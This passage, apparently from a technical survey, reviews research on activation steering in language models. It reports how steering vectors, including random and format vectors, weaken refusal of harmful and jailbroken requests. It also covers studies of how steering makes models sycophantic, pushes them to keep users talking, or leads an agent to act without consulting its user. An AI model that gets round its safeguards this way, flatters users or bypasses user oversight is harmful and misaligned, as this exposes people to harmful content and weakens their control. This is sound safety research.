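| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 55.8% → 55.0% |

Refusals of safe prompts fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. They fell most for Llama 2 7B, which initially refused more than half of the safe prompts. It also lost the most accuracy on MMLU. Newer models have less room for improvement. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B already complied with 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts.

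The results depend heavily on the threshold. These are the refusal rates for Llama 2 7B on XSTest at four settings.

| Threshold | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.60, the model refused more safe prompts than without steering, because SCANS misclassified many of them as harmful and steered the model towards refusing them. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 after comparing results on the test sets, so results on new requests will probably be somewhat worse. Their main safety tests also use plainly worded harmful requests, which are much easier to recognise than jailbreaks.

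## Steering that weakens refusal of harmful requests

Steering can also make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. This is an obvious risk when an operator steers against over-refusal, as SCANS does. But it also happens with vectors that have no apparent connection to refusal, including one that makes a model write in a particular data format.

Suppose again that a model refuses a request when its refusal score s is above a threshold T. A push of β away from refusal changes the outcome for requests with

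T < s ≤ T + β

Suppose the model refuses requests that score above a threshold T of 3.5. A plainly worded request for malware scores 5.0 and the same request inside a jailbreak scores 3.8, so the unsteered model refuses both. If steering lowers each score by 0.5, to 4.5 and 3.3, the model still refuses the plain request but answers the jailbreak. An operator who tested only plain requests would see no loss of safety.

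### Three tests of a steering vector

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this pattern in four real models. They wanted to know whether steering changes only the property it targets, and they split the question into three tests:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps closely related behaviours that should not change. When the aim is to reduce over-refusal, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests.
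- Robust specificity: the model keeps those related behaviours when conditions change, for example when a jailbreak accompanies the harmful request.

For each test, they calculate

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

where m is a measure on which higher is better, such as accuracy or safety.

The researchers steered the models to reduce over-refusal with five methods, using 256 training examples. For four of the methods, they tried to protect safety by including harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of desired behaviour. The fifth method removes part of the steering vector's overlap with a direction for justified refusals. To test robustness, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 published jailbreaks, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

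The table shows results for difference of means, the simplest method. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text.

| Model | Borderline harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
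| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Goyal and Daumé III tested 20 combinations of model and steering method. Only one caused a statistically significant loss of fluency or accuracy. Safety scores on plain harmful requests fell significantly in 4 combinations, by 0.07 to 0.10. With jailbreaks, safety scores fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30. The drop with jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.19 to 0.30, which they report as 35 to 55% relative to the unsteered score of 0.55.

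Including harmful requests in the training data did not prevent steering from weakening refusal. With a difference-of-means steering vector, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the jailbreak test fell by 0.28 whether or not the data included these requests.

In a plot of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This may explain why a vector that encourages the model to answer requests in that region also encourages it to answer disguised harmful ones. The plot shows only two dimensions, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It does match the toy example, in which the jailbreak brings a request close enough to the threshold for a small push to matter. The main safety tests of SCANS used plainly worded requests, so they measured control specificity but not robustness.

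The same weakness appeared in an experiment unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé III steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Steering barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with no supplied text (0.49 to 0.48), but lowered it from 0.46 to 0.25 when the text was irrelevant.

### Vectors built for other purposes

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting where developers steer a model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it prompts. The researchers tested two vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The first pushed the models towards helpful openings. It came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The second came from the difference in activations between questions with and without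 an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured text format. The researchers clamped the activations' projection onto this second vector to the average for prompts that asked for JSON.

As intended, the compliance vector reduced refusals on 100 harmless prompts by 2 to 17 points, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points. But both also increased harmful answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, even without a jailbreak. The compliance vector raised attack success in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. Its benefit in that model was tiny, since the model had refused only two of the 100 harmless prompts before steering. The JSON vector raised attack success in Llama 2 7B Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

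Attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request also succeeded more often with steering. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, one succeeded on 77% of HarmBench requests without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks, tested on 50 requests, also succeeded least often without steering and most often with the compliance vector. However, the JSON vector raised their success rates by only 4 and 6 points, or two and three requests. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

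The measured drop in refusals can depend heavily on the classifier used to identify them. On SorryBench, another set of harmful prompts, the compliance vector lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% (14 points) according to one refusal classifier and from 86% to 30% (56 points) according to another.

Xiong and colleagues also built a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless prompts with helpful openings and harmful prompts with refusals. In Llama 3 8B, attack success on plain requests was 5% with this mixed vector, compared with 4% without steering and 36% with the original vector in the same series of runs. Under the rewriting attack, it was 76% with the mixed vector, 73% without steering and 93% with the original vector. These results look better than those Goyal and Daumé III found with a similar mixture. But the mixed vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts only from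 two in 100 to one in 100, so it may have been safer partly because it changed the model's behavior less.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each steered model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both plainly worded and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

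Steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points when the requests were plainly worded. When the requests used a template, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points. The larger Qwen 2.5 models changed more than the smallest one, although they were safer before steering.

A trait's name did not reliably predict how its vector would affect attack success. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. But the vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights both lowered it. In the Qwen models, the apparent safety gain from the latter vector came with a sharp increase in refusals of harmless requests.

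The team used MMLU and a trivia test to check that steering had not simply damaged the models, and most scores changed little. But the MMLU check was uninformative for Gemma 7B, because the model scored 22.0% with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Random directions and harmless features

If a JSON vector can weaken refusal, perhaps almost any vector can. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by steering models in random directions. They again used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models refused. For a random vector v of length 1, the edit at every ordinary token was

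h′ = h + cμv

where μ is the average length of the activations at the steered layer and c sets the relative size of the push. With c = 0.5, for example, the push is half as long as an average activation.

Steering with random directions, 1,000 for each prompt, raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. The average rate was 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B at c = 0.75 and 3.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B at c = 0.5. In Llama, the rate was highest for requests about fraud and deception, at 13%, and only 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm.

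These steering strengths are large. In tests by Bhandari and Wade, Qwen 2.5 7B began to collapse when a vector meant to lengthen or shorten its reasoning exceeded 0.15 of the average activation length. A random direction is probably less disruptive than one that targets a behaviour. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1% at c = 0.75, though MMLU can miss damage to longer answers.

Qwen3 8B labelled each answer safe or unsafe. It was told to ignore disclaimers and to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe, so broken output could not inflate the harmful rate but could hide a loss of refusal. In Falcon3 7B, compliance with one test prompt peaked at 3% and then fell at higher steering strengths because the answers stopped making sense. People checked 100 of Llama's answers labelled unsafe, one for each prompt, and agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not check the answers labelled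 safe, so the true harmful rate could be higher if the judge missed harmful answers.

Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from an SAE that Goodfire had built for adjusting models safely. The average compliance rate was again 4.6%. On a single prompt, with the same layer and strength, the features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 points higher than random directions did. The most harmful features had innocent labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

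Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful prompt. This sounds worse than the average of 4.6%, but it largely follows from testing each feature on 100 prompts. If every attempt had an independent 4.6% chance of success, the share of features that succeeded at least once would be

1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The actual share is lower because the successes were concentrated in some features. Steering with the most harmful feature made the model comply with 35 of the 100 prompts. The paper gives two figures, 353 and 668, for the number of features that made the model comply with at least five prompts. The lower figure seems more likely, since random directions had the same average success rate and 387 of them made the model comply with at least five.

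Steering with a feature that made the model comply with a harmful prompt in one category usually had little effect on prompts in other categories. This makes it hard to screen features with a short test. Suppose steering with a feature makes the model comply with 5 of 100 harmful prompts, and an operator tests it on 20 of the 100, chosen at random. There is about a 32% chance that the sample includes none of the five.

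### How the first few tokens change the answer

Xiong and colleagues argue that steering weakens safety mainly by changing how an answer begins. Aligned models usually open a refusal with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is the product of two parts:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

If safety training mostly affects the first part, a model that starts with something other than a refusal may continue into a harmful answer.

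A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time. After a refusal it gives harmful content 1% of the time, and after any other opening 90% of the time. The overall harmful rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 ≈ 3%

If steering lowers the share of refusal openings to 70% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes

0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.90 ≈ 28%

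This would also explain why a formatting vector can weaken refusal. A JSON answer normally starts with a bracket instead of the "I cannot" that would begin a refusal.

To look for this effect, the team measured how much steering changed Llama 3 8B's and Gemma 7B's predictions for each token of 125 harmful answers written by another model. With both vectors, the predictions changed most at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then the difference settled at a lower level. This doesn't show that the early change causes the harmful answers. A more direct test would begin the steered model's answer with the unsteered model's opening words and check whether the steered model still refused.

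Li and Kasneci (2026) provide indirect support in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They learned corrections to steering vectors that restored the probability of refusal words on harmful requests. The corrections used only the first four tokens of each reply, yet they brought attack success close to or below the unsteered rate in three models.

The opening of an answer doesn't always show whether the model refused. *The Rogue Scalpel* describes answers that begin with a disclaimer and then comply. Llama 3.1 8B did this when researchers turned up the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface at its default settings. The model also presented some harmful answers as fiction.

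*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B. Steering the model away from refusal openings raised attack success from about 10% to 63% on 30 requests, so the opening affected whether the model complied. But after harmful fine-tuning, the same model began with a refusal and then gave harmful content on 22 of the 32 requests where its initial probability of refusing was above 0.9. Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result may not carry over to steering. Still, a test that looks only for refusal phrases at the start of an answer could miss harmful text later in the answer.

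Xiong and colleagues also suggest that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3 8B's activations at a late layer, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. They warn that such plots are only illustrative. Zhao and colleagues found that some activations track whether a model will refuse rather than whether it represents a request as harmful. The prompts might therefore have crossed because the model was about to answer them, rather than because it represented them as harmless.

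### Whether overlap with the refusal direction explains the damage

Li and colleagues propose a geometric cause. Let r̂ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Adding αv to an activation changes its projection onto r̂ by

α(v · r̂) = α‖v‖ cos θ

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and θ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is negative, steering with a positive α pushes the model away from refusal, whatever the vector was for.

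For each vector, the team compared this cosine with the change in attack success per unit of steering strength. With one of the two jailbreak templates, the cosine explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than one with a cosine of zero. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, where the cosine explained only 2% of the variation with this template but 88% with the other. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors.

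Korznikov and colleagues reject overlap with the refusal direction as an explanation for their results. The 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with that direction. Overlap explains the effect of random directions even less well. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the average activation therefore moves the projection onto the refusal direction by only about 1% of the average activation length. That might tip a request already close to the refusal threshold, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the harmful answers. Repeating the test with the overlapping part removed from the random vectors would settle whether it does.

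Li and colleagues ran this test on their CAA vectors by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction before steering. On average, this reduced the change in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B with one template, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore causes part of the damage, but much less than the correlations suggest. The cosine may predict the change so well because vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also affect other parts of the model's safety behaviour.

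The team offers two explanations for the remaining damage. Refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, or later layers may recreate the component they removed. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 refers to overlap with a refusal "subspace" (a set of directions) instead of a single direction.

Li and Kasneci compared the standard refusal direction with a learned one. They steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested them with plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. They found the learned direction by searching for the one whose removal best restored refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes to the intended behaviour and to refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and attack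 in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors undid less than half of the average increase in attack success in Qwen 2.5 14B and about one seventh of it in the other two models. Removing the learned direction instead undid nearly all of it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success fell well below the unsteered rate, so the corrected vector must have pushed that model towards refusal. A single direction can therefore account for most of the increase these vectors cause, but it isn't the one researchers normally use to represent refusal.

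The fifth method that Goyal and Daumé III tested reduced the overlap with justified refusals by design. Llama 3.1 8B still lost 0.25 on the jailbreak test with this method, close to the 0.28 it lost with a simple difference of means.

The overlap theory also predicts that reversing a vector should reverse its effect. Li and colleagues found roughly this, but in later experiments by Li and Kasneci, steering in either direction made Llama 3.1 8B less safe. The success rate of one type of attack rose by 29.9 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. One possible explanation is that strong steering disrupts refusal in general. Another is that each vector did damage in only one direction, but that direction differed between vectors. The figures are averages over three behaviours, and the unsteered rate was already too close to zero to fall much, so the average could still rise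 in both directions.

The two accounts may each be right about different vectors. CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy come from questions about how an assistant should behave, so their overlap with the refusal direction isn't surprising. Random directions and most SAE features barely overlap with it, and weaken refusal in some other way that nobody has yet identified.

An operator has good reason to distrust a vector with a clearly negative cosine, but a cosine near zero does not mean the vector is safe. Xiong and colleagues recommend running attacks on the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

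## Changes in behaviours that were not targeted

A steering vector that leaves refusal intact can still make a model more sycophantic, less careful with numbers or more likely to act without asking. An operator who tests only a few behaviours can easily miss these changes. Some researchers therefore steer one behaviour at a time and score the model on many others.

### Measuring every pair of behaviours

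Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects the others in a list of 67 behaviours. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. It includes empathy, use of analogies and strictness in refusing. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

For each behaviour, they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token position in one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

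The test prompts came from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, emotional messages, creative writing tasks and borderline harmful requests. This variety matters because a poem written by a model doesn't show how the model debugs code.

For each vector, the team chose five strengths within the range that had passed their tests for degenerate text. The model answered each prompt four times at each strength. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a 60% probability of a 2 and a 40% probability of a 3 gave a score of 2.4.

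For each prompt and each measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores. With α for the strength, ᾱ for the average strength and s for the score, the slope is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ)s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Suppose an operator steers towards empathy and measures thoroughness on one prompt. These scores are invented, and each is the average of four answers.

| Strength | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
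|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The average strength is 0, so

β = (−0.04 × 2.0 − 0.02 × 2.2 + 0.02 × 2.4 + 0.04 × 2.6) / 0.004 = 7

The strengths span a range of 0.08, so the fitted line rises by 7 × 0.08 = 0.56 points across it.

Averaging the slopes over all 96 prompts gives one entry in what Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix. Each row is a steered behaviour and each column a measured one. To check whether an entry could be noise, they divided the average slope by its standard error. If the average slope were 3 and the slopes had a standard deviation of 11, the result would be

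t = 3 / (11/√96) ≈ 2.7

If steering had no real effect, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 0.9% of the time (the p-value).

With so many tests, some entries will look significant by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 52 × 66 = 3,432 pairs of different behaviours, so a 5% threshold would produce about 172 false positives even if steering had no side effects at all. The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k where

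pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

It accepts the first k results, which is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the accepted results on average. In Gemma 3 4B, 1,124 pairs passed. That implies a cutoff of about 0.016, so the invented example would have passed too.

Significant side effects appeared in 33% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen. A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, but some changes were much larger. Steering Gemma 3 4B to give clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. In the same model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only nine.

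In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The team also rebuilt the matrix twice, once from each half of the prompts. The rankings of the entries correlated at 0.73 to 0.86 between the halves, and at least 99% of the largest effects had the same sign in both.

### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix for each model. In other words, a fairly good approximation of the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

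Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how strongly vector i drives the pattern and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j responds to it. The pattern runs from elaborate answers to terse ones. A vector that makes answers more elaborate tends to bring more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching, and less punchy writing.

The pattern does not seem to arise just because the judge rates longer answers higher, since the largest pattern in the same ratings of unsteered answers explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance. Changes in answer length alone explained 11 to 19% of the variation in side effects. The vectors that contributed most to the pattern also changed length the most, so steering probably changes how much the model includes in its answers, which in turn changes many ratings.

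Controlling for elaboration would not remove all the side effects, because 43 to 50% of the significant ones came mostly from something else. In the two Gemma models, the shared pattern accounted for less than half of the effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with about 60% in Qwen.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B while it worked as an agent that could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help. Vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference all mainly changed how readily the model acted without consulting the user. Steering towards autonomy reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Even the vector for deference made the model ask less and act more.

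Part of this overlap comes from the measurements, because Yap's simple score for autonomy is 1 if the model never asks the user anything, and the score for deference is 1 if it does. Still, an operator who steers an agent towards persistence would want to know whether it has also stopped checking with the user.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

One way to look for side effects that takes little computation is to compare steering vectors before using them. If the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering one may also change the other. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

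But the side effect between two behaviours can depend on which one is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. When the prompts were randomly split in half, both halves showed the same two signs at least 95% of the time, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

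No symmetric measure of similarity can predict such a pair correctly. Let f be any measure for which f(v_A, v_B) = f(v_B, v_A), and let g be any rule that turns the similarity into a forecast. Then

forecast for A on B = g(f(v_A, v_B)) = g(f(v_B, v_A)) = forecast for B on A

If the real effects are +0.3 and −0.3, at least one forecast has the wrong sign, whether the forecasts use cosine similarity, the distance between vectors or a formula based on either.

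Opposite signs are possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that reveals it. As a toy example, give each behaviour a steering vector v and a reading vector r, and let the behaviour's score change by the dot product of the two:

- Thoroughness: v_A = (1, 0) and r_A = (1, −1)
- Uncertainty disclosure: v_B = (0, 1) and r_B = (1, 1)

Each steering vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises uncertainty disclosure by 1 (v_A · r_B = 1), but steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1 (v_B · r_A = −1). The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, which would suggest no side effect in either direction.

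If the two effects in a pair have opposite signs in 26% of pairs, a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity must get half of those signs wrong, but it could still get 87% of all signs right. In practice, plain cosine similarity predicted the size and sign of effects poorly. For behaviours left out when fitting the prediction, it explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen.

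The best of several variants explained at most 23%. Whitened cosine, which gives less weight to directions in which activations already vary a lot, was best for the Gemma models, while plain cosine was best for Qwen. An operator would need to measure the side effects first to know which variant to use.

Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. The estimated correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models. A useful check would need a clear positive correlation, and the data ruled out even a moderate one. Low similarity to the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe. These tests used borderline requests without jailbreaks, which may be why the results differ from the strong correlations that Li and colleagues found for attack success.

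Other simple comparisons of activations have also failed to predict the effects of steering. Yap's vectors for tool use and risk calibration were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.017, yet both made the agent ask the user less often. With the risk vector, however, the agent often stopped using tools altogether. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that a larger gap between the activations for positive and negative examples did not predict better steering, even of the targeted behaviour.

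### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects by estimating what a vector becomes as it passes through later layers. Their method uses only the unsteered model's answers:

1. They record activations at the layer where steering would occur and at a later one, four or five layers further on.
2. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
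3. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. To forecast the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j, they calculate

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The rule can handle opposite signs because it treats the steered and measured behaviours differently. In the toy example, if W left both vectors unchanged, the forecasts would correctly be +1 and −1. The team fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, compared with about 128,000 for the full matrix.

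The method was tested on behaviours whose measured side effects it had not used. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it predicted the sign correctly 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign was correct 50 to 58% of the time.

The advantage over cosine similarity was much smaller. Plain cosine similarity got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10% of predictions, and the differences from the new method were within the margin of error. The new method was clearly better at ranking side effects, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also needs only a probe for the behaviour it forecasts, not a working steering vector.

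The forecasts are much less useful for finding the largest side effects. The top 10% of predictions included only 18 to 23% of them, though the predicted direction was right for at least 90% of those. How much a behaviour changes depends largely on the behaviour itself. Listing the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors found more of the large effects, but requires results from earlier steering. An operator with such results could use them to choose what to test, and use the forecast to guess whether each behaviour will increase or decrease.

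The method also depends on judge models. The same judge provided the scores for training the probes and for testing the forecasts, so a bias in the judge could affect both without lowering the measured accuracy. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, at a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers that both rated. As a human check, one author corrected ratings drafted by a language model for 15 behaviours, but agreement with the judge reached the team's standard for only four. Better probes would probably help most, because replacing the forecast activation change with the real one improved the results only slightly.

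*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) predicted the side effects of steering with 300 SAE features in each of four models, using measures such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours and how often the feature is active together with others. These predictions were better than simpler ones based on how often or how strongly a feature was active, but the most useful measures differed between models.

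Choosing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with good forecasts reduced unwanted changes for the same size of effect in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. The benefit was partial in Gemma 2 2B and unconfirmed in Pythia 70M. Duan measured changes in other SAE features rather than in written answers, so it is unclear how much a user would notice.

### SteeringSafety and its measure of entanglement

The matrix by Ong and colleagues relies on one judge's ratings. *SteeringSafety*, formerly called *SteeringControl*, instead combines 18 existing datasets, many of them with fixed correct answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, group these into nine areas:

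| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests answered |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers about people |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that conflict with the supplied text |
| Extrinsic hallucination | False answers to factual questions |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, claims to be human-like, attempts to keep users talking |
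| Reasoning | Multiple-choice questions, from simple to expert level |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and changes of meaning when rewording a text |
| Normative judgement | Everyday moral judgements and political views |

The 2026 version tests CAA and four other methods, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DIM removes a difference-of-means direction, and ACE uses the corrected form of removal that Marshall and colleagues proposed. PCA adds the direction in which the activations vary most, and LAT does something similar at several layers, using differences between random pairs of activations.

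Siu and colleagues steered the models to reduce each kind of bias and hallucination, and to stop refusing harmful requests. They did not steer towards refusal because, they argued, this makes models refuse everything, and the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. But those requests were plainly harmful, and a safeguard could help more against jailbreaks. Their results therefore don't show the side effects of steering towards refusal, as an operator would for safety.

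The benchmark scores the intended effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. With y for the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ for the steered one, both between 0 and 1,

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the gap, so the effectiveness is 0.5. Siu and colleagues use "entanglement" for unintended changes in other areas. Over n datasets,

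entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If steering changes the scores on three other datasets by +2, −2 and −20 percentage points, the entanglement is √[(4 + 4 + 400)/3] ≈ 11.7 points, whereas the average size of the changes is 8 points.

The formula counts improvements in the same way as harm. Siu and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of the squared total that came from harmful changes, which was 84.3%. They left out political views because neither direction counts as better. Each entry in the next table gives the entanglement in percentage points, followed by the harmful share.

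| Area affected | Steered against refusal | Steered against hallucination | Steered against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
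| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

The largest drops, of up to 76%, were in social behaviours. Removing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to try to keep users talking. It also lowered scores for moral judgement by up to 26%. Llama became much worse on moral judgement and explicit bias, while Qwen barely changed on either.

Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, hallucination steering shifted them by up to 28% to the left and up to 25% to the right. In a further test on Llama, steering towards better moral judgement with ACE or CAA increased both kinds of bias.

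Siu and colleagues suggest that such links arise because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so steering along one concept's direction also affects other concepts. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it.

The small measured effect on reasoning may understate the damage, because the models answered each multiple-choice question with a single token, and this format can hide damage to longer answers. Other answers were limited to 64 tokens. The standard set-up also discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on harmless instructions too much. Without that filter, steering against refusal and hallucination often worked better but more than doubled the entanglement. Conditional steering reduced the entanglement but did not eliminate it.

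No steering method was best in every case. DIM and ACE worked best for removing refusal, while PCA and LAT were more promising against hallucination in some models. Methods used for the same purpose also had different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but CAA increased it.

Another way to compare methods is to divide effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can favour a method that has very little effect. LAT's ratio for reducing bias was above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, although no method achieved 20% of the possible improvement in bias on those models.

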